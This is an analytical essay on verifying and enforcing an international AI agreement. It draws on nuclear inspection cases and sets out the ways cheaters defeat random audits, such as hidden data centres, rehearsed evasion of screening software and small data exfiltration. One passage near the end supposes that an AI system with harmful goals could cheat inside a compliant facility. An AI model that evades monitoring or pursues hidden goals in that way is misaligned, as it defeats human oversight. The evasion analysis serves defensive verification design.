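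Forty years later, Roberts added obstacles that Iklé had not expected. Many of America's allies had come to distrust U.S. evidence after poorly supported accusations, such as the claim that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts also suspected that some governments found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to act on it. In a treaty with many members, a violation may also threaten only a few of them. For example, Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear program, as did East Asian states in Iraq's.

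### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea is the best example of a small discrepancy exposing a large lie. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985, but its inspection agreement with the IAEA took effect only in April 1992. That May it submitted a list of its nuclear material. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that North Korea's foreign minister promised the agency could see anything it liked, even places not on the list.

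North Korea said it had separated a small amount of plutonium from used reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste from the process. By July 1992 the results had begun to contradict North Korea's account, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that the plutonium and the waste were like two gloves that didn't match. The composition of the waste implied that there was more plutonium somewhere, and the composition of the plutonium implied more waste. The samples also suggested several operations instead of one, but they couldn't show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

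The agency then looked for the missing waste, which is much harder to hide than plutonium. Blix explained that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste. Satellite pictures showed two likely storage sites. One was a building that inspectors had visited and thought had only one storey, but it also had a lower floor, which had since been buried. Somebody had covered the other site with earth and planted trees on it. According to an account on a United Nations website, the pictures came from the United States.

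In February 1993, the agency demanded a special inspection of both sites, its first such demand for an undeclared location. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military. In March it announced it would leave the NPT. On April 1, about nine months after the first discrepancies, the IAEA's governing board found the country in breach of its inspection agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

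A few samples had discredited North Korea's declaration and given the agency good grounds to demand wider access, which was nearly everything a supporter of sparse inspection could want from them. But the agency did not get that access, and North Korea kept its plutonium. According to WISE, an organization critical of nuclear power, North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT in June 1993, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

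In May 1994, North Korea began unloading the fuel from its reactor. The agency wanted to measure selected rods to learn how long the fuel had been in use, and so how much plutonium the country could have made. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported Blix's warning that the opportunity would be gone within days. According to NK News' *May 30, JUCHE 82 (1994)*, the way North Korea removed the rods made the later tests impossible.

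That October, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two new reactors. The American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, gave sanctions much of the credit for North Korea's decisions, according to Roberts. The freeze lasted about eight years. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, 14 years after the samples showed that its declaration was false.

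Inspectors took the samples during an ordinary check of North Korea's declaration, from material the country itself presented. They learned of the two suspicious sites from intelligence. Random selection played no significant part in either discovery.

### Iran from 2003 to 2026

In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group publicly described a secret nuclear site at Natanz. Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix at the IAEA, asked Iran about the site in September and visited it the following February, according to Daily Alert's summary of an agency report. Iran acknowledged that it was building two plants there to enrich uranium with centrifuges. It also said it had never tested a centrifuge with nuclear material anywhere, including at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. The IAEA asked to visit the workshop and take samples (IAEA, 2003).

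When inspectors arrived, they found considerable changes to the building, and the board of the IAEA (2003) worried that these might have spoiled the samples. But the samples taken in August still contained particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that matched nothing Iran had declared. Samples from Natanz contained other kinds of highly enriched particles. Iran attributed the particles to contamination from imported centrifuge parts.

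The particles led to much larger admissions, listed in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). In October, Iran acknowledged that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at Kalaye after all. The tests used 1.9 kilograms of gas that Iran had previously said was lost through leaking valves. Iran also admitted that it had run a nine-year program to enrich uranium with lasers and had separated a small quantity of plutonium. In November, it suspended enrichment and accepted a stricter inspection agreement.

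Iran's explanation for the particles was probably mostly true. In 2005, the agency concluded that the evidence tended to support a foreign origin for most of the highly enriched uranium. A finding like this can expose a cheater even if it doesn't prove what inspectors first suspected, because the cheater has to explain it and inspectors can check the explanation.

Exposure may also have ended part of the program. The IAEA later assessed that Iran's coordinated work on weapons had stopped by the end of 2003. A 2007 US National Intelligence Estimate judged with high confidence that Iran stopped mainly because of pressure and scrutiny after its secret work came to light. The American invasion of neighboring Iraq in March 2003 presumably also contributed to the decision.

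But Iran kept its ability to enrich uranium, and the formal response was slow. In November 2003, the board deplored Iran's past breaches and warned that further serious ones would bring an "immediate response", according to 4NI's *IAEA slams Iran over nuclear treaty 'breaches'* (2003). The board didn't find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006, when Iran was already resuming enrichment. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December, more than three years after the samples from Kalaye.

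A 2015 agreement with six world powers limited Iran's enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left it in 2018, although the IAEA was reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits, and Iran began to exceed them the following year. Meanwhile, the agency had begun investigating traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Between 2020 and 2024, its board passed five resolutions calling on Iran to cooperate, according to a later IAEA resolution. Diplomacy sometimes prevented even this mild response. In September 2021, Western powers dropped a planned rebuke after Iran agreed to prolong some monitoring, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*.

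In May 2025, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concluded that three of the sites had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s. On June 12, the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance. Iran replied that it would open a new enrichment plant at a secret location and install newer centrifuges, according to Chronicle India's *IAEA Finds Iran in Non-Compliance with Nuclear Obligations* (2025).

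Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined in bombing its nuclear sites. The IAEA (2025) reported that by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities. But when the board passed another resolution that month, Iran cancelled an agreement on how inspections would resume at the bombed sites (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). A second war began in February 2026. In June, the board again demanded access but did not refer Iran to the Security Council (Ynetnews, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access to nuclear*).

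In October 2026, inspectors still had no access to key sites in Iran, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from the day of the Israeli attack. The agency can't establish where the material is now or how much is left, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). At 60 percent enrichment, 440.9 kilograms would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity.

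### A radar and a missile

In the North Korean and Iranian cases, an international agency inspected a country's civil nuclear program. Panda distinguishes this from arms control, in which states check on one another. An AI agreement between the United States and China might work more like arms control, with no board of governors to decide who is in the wrong.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 let the United States and the Soviet Union build new early-warning radars only along their borders, facing outward, so that neither could use them to guide a nationwide missile defense. In 1983, American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia and facing across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space. President Reagan told Congress in January 1984 that the radar almost certainly violated the treaty.

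The radar was the size of a large building and visible to satellites, so nobody could deny that it existed, but the two governments argued about its purpose for years. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator, complained that the American debate over Soviet violations was lost in "technical and legalistic trivia" and ignored the military balance. The United States stayed in the treaty but eventually refused to conclude a new agreement on long-range weapons until the radar came down. In 1989, under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar, which never went into operation, and the Soviet foreign minister admitted that building it had broken the treaty.

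This is the most encouraging of the cases, although it took six years and a change of Soviet leadership. The radar would have been useful only after years of visible construction, so even a slow response came in time. The United States could also withhold something Gorbachev wanted. A secret AI training run, by contrast, might take only three months, and the developer could copy the finished model to another country the same day.

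The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned all ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, ended worse. Routine inspections under the treaty had stopped in 2001, and in July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia, on the basis of intelligence, of having tested a banned missile. Russia denied the charge and went on to deploy the missile. After protesting for more than four years, the United States withdrew in August 2019, which left both countries free to build such missiles, though Russia already had some. The American response was close to the purely restorative one that Iklé had warned would do little to deter.

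Neither of these findings came from a random sample, so all four cases are better evidence about the response to detection than about the chance of it. They also make deterrence seem to fail more often than it does, because a government that decides not to cheat leaves no case to study. Roberts points out that the United States joined more than 30 arms control measures in the four decades after Iklé wrote, and that many states complied.

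### Fixing the response in advance

Governments that might hesitate to punish a violation after finding it could decide on the penalty beforehand. The idea dates back to at least 1946, when the American negotiator Bernard Baruch proposed international control of atomic energy, with swift punishment for violators that no country could veto. The Soviet plan of the same year would have given every member six months to pass laws punishing violations, according to *Arms inspection* (Finkelstein, 1962). The two governments agreed on neither plan.

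The 2015 agreement with Iran came closer to an automatic penalty. Any party to it could complain to the Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its promises. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so under this "snapback" procedure no single country could block the sanctions.

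A country still had to trigger the snapback, and Britain, France and Germany waited until August 2025, six years after Iran first exceeded the limits and two months before the mechanism was due to expire. For most of that time, they had hoped to save the agreement, and using the snapback would have ended it. When the sanctions returned in September, Russia and China refused to recognize them. Making a penalty automatic prevents a veto from blocking it, but powerful countries that oppose the penalty can still refuse to enforce it.

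A penalty is easier to carry out if it means stopping a benefit. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, bars its members from selling certain chemicals to non-members. Members of an AI agreement could supply one another with chips or share safety research, and suspend these benefits for any member that broke the rules. The suspension would also hurt the suppliers, so they would be tempted to make exceptions.

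An AI agreement could tie the penalty to a missed deadline for opening the selected records. Refusal to cooperate is much easier to prove than a secret weapons program, and the IAEA board based its formal findings against North Korea and Iran on it. Neither country had given the IAEA a chance to obtain proof of a weapons program quickly. The board found North Korea in breach for refusing access to records and sites, and Iran in breach for failing to cooperate over undeclared material (IAEA, 2025). In Cankaya's design, a missing record already fails the audit. With a missed deadline as the trigger, nobody would have to agree on what the records contained, and an unexplained hardware fault would not set off the penalty by itself.

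Proof would help more with Iklé's problem of doubt if outsiders could check it. The commitments in Cankaya's design could provide such proof for some violations. If a third country held copies of the hashes, it could confirm that the prover had handed over a record that didn't match. The certificates in *Calling Out Cheaters* similarly prove to outsiders which party cheated. But a government that doesn't want to act will probably find another reason not to, even when the evidence is beyond dispute, as it was for the existence of the radar at Krasnoyarsk.

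### Why a harsher threat may deter less

Raising L makes cheating less attractive only if the cheater believes the other side will impose the penalty. Harsher penalties usually hurt the punisher more, so w tends to fall as L rises. The invented figures in the next table show how raising L can therefore fail to strengthen deterrence.

| Penalty | Loss compared with gain | Chance that the other side carries it out | Detection needed |
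|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Equal | 90% | 56% |
| Moderate | 4 times as large | 60% | 33% |
| Severe | 19 times as large | 10% | 50% |
| Ruinous | 99 times as large | 0.5% | Impossible |

The moderate penalty deters best here. The ruinous one would need a detection probability of 200 percent, because the cheater expects it so rarely.

President Kennedy made a threat of this kind during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when he said that a single nuclear missile launched from Cuba would bring a "full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union. Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff* reproduces a passage in which Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, calls such a response irrational and probably inconsistent with Kennedy's own policy of matching the response to the provocation. Threatening to end an AI agreement over one forbidden computation would have the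 same weakness, because both governments would know in advance that the injured side would lose the inspections and all the other benefits of the agreement.

One way to make such a threat believable is to hand the decision to someone less likely to hesitate. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling mentions teaming up with an impulsive ally and proposals to let military commanders use nuclear weapons without asking the president. These examples also show the danger that someone who doesn't hesitate may act on a false alarm.

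Graduated penalties avoid much of this problem. The first step can be small enough to be automatic, such as checking ten times as many records for the next three months. This puts little burden on the verifier, does limited harm to a prover who turns out to be innocent, and makes a second violation easier to catch. Governments can decide on heavier penalties themselves when the evidence is stronger. However, if one violation is enough to achieve the forbidden aim, the prover may willingly accept a small penalty, so the first step has to be heavier where a single violation could do serious harm.

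### When the cheater has already been caught

A covert adversary is careful because it wants to keep its cheating hidden. Once it has been caught, it may have no more reason to be careful than Cankaya's open attacker, who can fail as often as it likes. In the earlier example with a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000, removing the penalty doubled the most profitable number of violations, from about 500 to about 1,000. If a prover has already been penalized and can also keep its gains from new violations, the audit gives it no reason to stop.

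The cases fit this quite well. After the IAEA found North Korea in breach, the country destroyed the evidence that would have shown how much plutonium it had made. Iran responded to the 2025 finding with a new hidden plant, and to the next resolution by cancelling an agreement on inspections. Inspectors need the prover's permission to work on its territory, so the prover can punish the verifier for a finding by expelling them. A verifier that expects this may prefer not to report a minor violation, which lowers w further.

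To deter a second offense, the verifier has to leave the prover with something to lose. It can hold back some penalties after the first offense, or restore benefits in stages as the prover lets inspectors in and answers their questions. The deals with North Korea in 1994 and Iran in 2015 both offered benefits that the other side could withdraw, and both restrained the most worrying activities for several years.

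The danger is that other governments will see that getting caught leads to a deal. Suppose the warehouse owner who loses a $9 million business can expect a new licence worth $7 million after promising to behave. The real loss is then only $2 million, and the detection probability needed to deter the first offense rises from 10 to 33 percent. The verifier could limit this effect by restoring the benefits slowly and never quite in full, so that a prover who is caught is better off stopping than continuing, but would have been better off still had it never cheated.

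## Which adversaries does random inspection fail to deter?

Even when audits are unpredictable and penalties are certain, random inspection fails to deter some provers, because at least one premise of the deterrence argument is false in their case.

### Cheating where nobody draws a sample

A verifier can sample only the units on its list, so its audits don't deter a prover from cheating elsewhere. Iraq took advantage of this in the 1980s. It had joined the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors and fuel at the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad and found nothing missing. Meanwhile, thousands of people worked on a secret program to enrich uranium, partly at other sites and partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit. Checking the declared fuel ten times as often would not have exposed this work. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security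 Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere, and they uncovered the program within months.

Hidden AI data centers would pose the same problem. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates how large one would have to be for other countries to find it. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip introduced in 2022) draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is visible from space. One program for classifying satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four smaller ones. Smaller sites look much like ordinary commercial buildings. These estimates assume nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is trying to hide it, even a site with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice.

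According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, data centers above 100,000 H100s are hard to hide, but ruling out a secret project on undeclared chips is a significant challenge. The draft would require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. A group that size is about 600 times smaller than the sites satellites can reliably find.

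Inspecting buildings at random would not close this gap. Millions of commercial customers use as much electricity as a small data center. If one building in a million held a secret data center, 1,000 random visits would have a 0.1 percent chance of finding it.

Tracking the chips, as Shavit proposes, is more promising than searching for secret data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also recommends it, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

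That first search could still miss many chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the research organization Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace most of the rest, but would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. That million is a rough and uncomfortably high upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

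Satellites, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would have to help with the remaining cases. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* likewise presents satellite images as one of several methods.

### An agreement is about as strong as its weakest part

Cankaya leaves undeclared sites out of his draft, which is reasonable for an engineering paper. But Baker and colleagues explain that a verifier can't ignore them, because a prover that wants to minimize its risk will cheat wherever detection is least likely. The chance of detection under the whole agreement is therefore roughly the chance in its weakest part.

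Suppose a forbidden training run has a 95 percent chance of detection in a declared data center and a 10 percent chance in a hidden one. The prover will choose the hidden one, so the agreement has a 10 percent chance of detecting the run. Doubling the random checks in declared data centers would raise the chance of detection there to 99.75 percent, but the chance in a hidden one would still be 10 percent.

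Baker and colleagues attach two caveats to this rule. A prover may accept a higher risk in one place because cheating elsewhere would cost too much, as building a secret data center might. It can also divide the project between several places, which may raise or lower its total risk. Suppose the whole project has a 70 percent chance of detection in declared data centers and a 60 percent chance at a hidden site. At half the size, the chances are 45 percent and 20 percent, because small sites are much harder to find. If the prover splits the project and the two risks are independent, its chance of getting caught is

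1 − 0.55 × 0.80 = 56%

which is lower than in either place alone. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this by setting the limit for each part of the agreement below the limit for the whole, perhaps at half.

Strict monitoring may weaken an agreement by making secret projects harder to notice. One reader of Cankaya's draft argued that if monitored chips become slow and awkward to use, honest work will move to unmonitored ones along with the forbidden work, and the added ordinary activity there would help hide a secret project.

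### Cheaters that need secrecy only for a while

Random inspection can fail to deter cheaters who, unlike covert adversaries, fear discovery only until they have what they want. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a rushed project to build a bomb from reactor fuel that the IAEA was inspecting. Inspectors would have noticed the missing fuel on a later visit, but Iraq hoped to have a weapon by then. Bombing in January 1991 stopped the project.

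Detection helps against such a cheater only if it comes early enough to respond. The earlier prover, for example, makes 10,000 forbidden requests a day and has about a 0.65 percent chance of being flagged each day. Suppose the two governments need 60 days after a flag to investigate it and agree on a response that would stop the project.

| Time the project needs | Chance of a flag before it ends | Chance of a flag early enough to stop it |
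|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 18% | 0% |
| 90 days | 44% | 18% |
| 180 days | 69% | 54% |
| 365 days | 91% | 86% |

Doubling the number of checks would raise the chance of stopping the 90-day project from 18 to 32 percent. Cutting the response time from 60 days to 10 would alone raise it from 18 to 40 percent. Baker and colleagues list temporarily pausing the suspicious computers among the steps a verifier might demand when the evidence is ambiguous. If the agreement allowed this during an investigation, the verifier could respond long before it was sure of the cause. But a pause would also punish honest provers for false alarms, so it would have to be short or cover few chips.

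Late discovery does little to deter a government if its covert project would make it too powerful to punish, or if it only needs to hide its preparations for an attack.

A party can also give up secrecy. Members of the NPT may leave after three months' notice, and no inspection can deter a government from doing openly what the treaty lets it do. Inspections can only prevent a secret head start. How long the others have to respond then depends on what the agreement allowed its members to keep. If a government could finish a dangerous model 90 days after disconnecting the verifier's equipment, the others would have 90 days, plus the notice period if the government waited for it to end. Removing the fast networks between racks of chips, as Plan A proposes, would lengthen this time and make secret training harder. But a government that had stored the parts nearby could reinstall them fairly quickly.

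### When one violation is enough

Sparse sampling relies on cheaters needing many violations to reach their goal, but stealing a finished AI model takes only one. Once a thief has copied the file, they can run the model indefinitely on chips that no agreement covers, and nobody can be sure of recovering every copy. Even if the verifier checks one transfer in ten, the thief has a 90 percent chance of avoiding the check.

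Rules that allow no exceptions are also hard to verify, because a prover could break one with very little computing. Baker and colleagues therefore aim to verify rules that cover, say, 90 percent of a model's training data, but not necessarily rules that cover all of it.

To prevent model theft, guarding a data center's exits makes more sense than sampling what passes through them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using strong security to keep models inside a data center and then monitoring that data center closely. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a method for limiting what can leave over the network. The method combines commitments with random checks, as Cankaya's design does, but the prover must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would have predicted each sampled output well.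 The better the prediction, the less hidden information an output can carry.

A limit on unexplained information in outputs can make stealing a model very slow. Suppose a pod of chips generates a billion tokens a day and the rules allow a tenth of a bit of unexplained information per token. At most 12.5 megabytes of hidden data could then leave the pod each day. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 219 years through one pod, or 80 days through 1,000 pods at once. To steal it faster, a thief would have to exceed the limit in a great many outputs, and random checks are good at catching violations that frequent.

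The limit does much less to protect small secrets. A one-megabyte document, which is longer than most books, could leave a single pod in about two hours. Other methods are also weak at this scale. Baker and colleagues doubt that whistleblowers or interviews would reliably reveal a small forbidden use of an advanced model, since so few people need to know about it. They also doubt that power meters would, since a small use can fall within the meters' margin of error. They think security features on the chips and network taps might verify even small uses, but neither is ready to withstand a determined government. Until they are, preventing a single harmful use depends mainly on who has access to the model and which requests it refuses.

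### Cheating that has passed a rehearsal

More checks don't help if none of them can detect the violation, and a prover can search for violations the checks miss by practising on a copy of the inspection system.

Volkswagen did something similar with the emissions tests for its diesel cars. The company knew exactly how regulators ran the tests, so it could program cars to recognize a test and keep pollution low only until it ended. About 11 million cars had the software when regulators exposed it in 2015. Testing more cars in the same way would not have revealed the cheating, which began to come to light when researchers measured the exhaust of cars on the road.

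Cankaya expects rehearsal to give an attacker only limited help. The attacker would have to get past every layer at once and find a weakness that outside experts had missed when they openly tested the design. It could not switch off the verifier's equipment, because the verifier would notice that hashes had stopped arriving. It would have to make the equipment keep producing believable false records, which would also have to pass any better test the verifier might apply years later.

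How much the layers help depends on what the prover still doesn't know after rehearsing. Suppose there are five layers, and on every attempt a rehearsed attack has an independent 90 percent chance of getting past each one. One attempt succeeds 59 percent of the time, and ten in a row succeed only about 0.5 percent of the time, so layers work very well against this kind of attack. But many attacks on software either always work or never do. If the prover has confirmed on a copy of the system that its attack gets past all five layers, repeating the attack adds little risk. The main remaining risk is that the real system differs from the copy. If the prover puts the chance of an important difference at 5 percent, it expects at most a 5 percent chance of detection, even if it commits a million violations.

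The verifier should therefore keep changing the real system. If it replaced the screening software every three months, and each new version had an independent 5 percent chance of detecting the violation, the prover's risk of being caught would reach 46 percent after three years. Each new version could also expose anything the prover had done before. Against physical tampering, Cankaya would rely mainly on guards and random inspections of the equipment.

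However, the prover will want to examine any software that reads its secrets, so it will usually be able to rehearse against the new version too. The verifier could delay this by choosing at random from a large set of approved programs, but the prover could eventually rehearse against all of them. Rehearsal is probably most dangerous for rules that require judgment, because rewording a request may be enough to pass inspection. It is probably least dangerous for exact re-execution, because the prover would have to make a false record match the recomputed result.

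### Cheaters with too much to gain or too little to lose

The deterrence threshold G/(G + L) approaches 100 percent as the gain G grows relative to the loss L. If the gain is 1,000 times the loss, even a 99.8 percent chance of detection isn't enough to deter cheating. A government might see AI this way if it believed that the first country to build a far more capable system would dominate all the others.

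Desperation has the same effect. Suppose the warehouse owner with $1 million to gain and a $9 million business to lose already has an 80 percent chance of going bankrupt for other reasons. The expected loss from discovery falls to $1.8 million, and the detection probability needed to deter the owner rises from 10 to 36 percent. A government that expects to lose a war or an election may similarly discount penalties that would mostly fall on its successors.

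Random inspection fails to deter a government that will accept almost any risk to get what it wants. Even if few governments are this reckless, the agreement has to last for years, and a government that is cautious when it signs may be desperate later. Inspection can still be useful when it doesn't deter. An aim worth almost any risk will often take a large project, which random checks are likely to find, and the other side can then try to stop it.

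Inspectors alone can't stop the project. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a system that keeps all advanced AI chips in monitored buildings, where inspectors make sure that any chips they can't monitor properly stay switched off. As a last resort, an operator could cut the power to a whole building. These measures work well against a company, but a government that has decided to cheat controls the operator and the police outside. The other side would then need chips that stop working without its approval, or a willingness to use force. Either would be much harder to agree on than random checks.

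Another reader of Cankaya's draft pointed out that the cheater might be an AI system inside a facility whose owner is complying. The records would be truthful and would match when the verifier reran the computation, so only a check of what the system was doing could reveal the problem. Deterrence also depends on the cheater caring what happens to it after it is caught, and an AI system with harmful goals may not. The threat of exposure could still push the owner to control the system better.

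### When one party gains and another pays

The deterrence formulas assume that whoever decides to cheat also bears the loss. Cankaya's worst case is a government and all its companies acting together. This is the hardest case to detect, but deterrence is simpler because there is only one party to deter.

Suppose a company would gain $1 billion from a forbidden training run if it went undetected. If inspectors discovered the run, the company would pay a $1 billion fine instead, and its government would lose $99 billion in trade and other benefits. If the government made the decision and received the gain, a 1 percent chance of detection would be enough to deter it, but deterring the company takes a 50 percent chance. The government could punish the company more heavily, but a company can't pay more than it owns, and the government may be reluctant to ruin an important one.

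A government can also avoid most of the penalty by blaming an individual when it is hard to tell who was responsible. In 2004, A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment program, confessed on television to passing nuclear technology to other countries. The president pardoned him the next day, and people still argue about how much the army knew.

Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and governments to report violations in their own data centers or territory. Companies and governments should usually notice a violation before foreign inspectors do, so failing to report it would suggest that they were involved. The rule would give governments a good reason to watch their companies, but only if they expect to lose less by reporting a violation than by staying silent. If inspectors have a 30 percent chance of discovering a violation, and discovery would cost the government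 $99 billion, the penalty for reporting must be below about $30 billion. It should probably be far lower, or the government may prefer not to look for violations.

An inspector can also take a bribe. To keep inspectors from stealing the prover's secrets, Cankaya suggests that inspection teams include people of diverse backgrounds who watch one another. This would also make bribery riskier. If each inspector has a 20 percent chance of accepting a bribe and otherwise reports the offer, a prover that needs to bribe three inspectors succeeds less than 1 percent of the time. A prover that fears exposure would then have as much reason to avoid bribery as to avoid the violation.

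The hardest case may be a faction inside a government, such as a military intelligence service that hides a project from its own leaders. A threat against the country can't deter the leaders from something they don't know about, and the faction may expect the leaders to protect it if the project is discovered. A faction that opposes the agreement might even want inspectors to find a violation, because that could end the agreement. More inspection would then make cheating more attractive to the faction. The other side would be wise to give the leaders a way to expose and punish the faction without losing the agreement.

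| Cheater | Premise that fails | What would have to supplement random inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Works at an undeclared site | The verifier's list is complete | Chip tracking, satellites, intelligence, whistleblowers |
| Needs secrecy only for a while | Detection comes in time to matter | Frequent checks, short pauses during investigations |
| Withdraws openly | The cheater wants to stay hidden | Limits on what members can keep ready, plans for a quick response |
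| Needs one or a few violations | The aim takes many violations | Strong security, limits on data leaving the site, control of access |
| Has rehearsed its evasion | A check recognizes the violation | Different kinds of checks, changing software, inspection of the equipment |
| Values winning above any penalty | Getting caught costs more than cheating gains | Means of stopping the project, such as control over the chips |
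| Is an AI system in a compliant facility | The cheater fears the consequences of getting caught | Controls on the system by its owner, checks on what it does |
| Takes the gain while others pay | The party that decides also bears the loss | Penalties for the people responsible, duties to report, mixed inspection teams |
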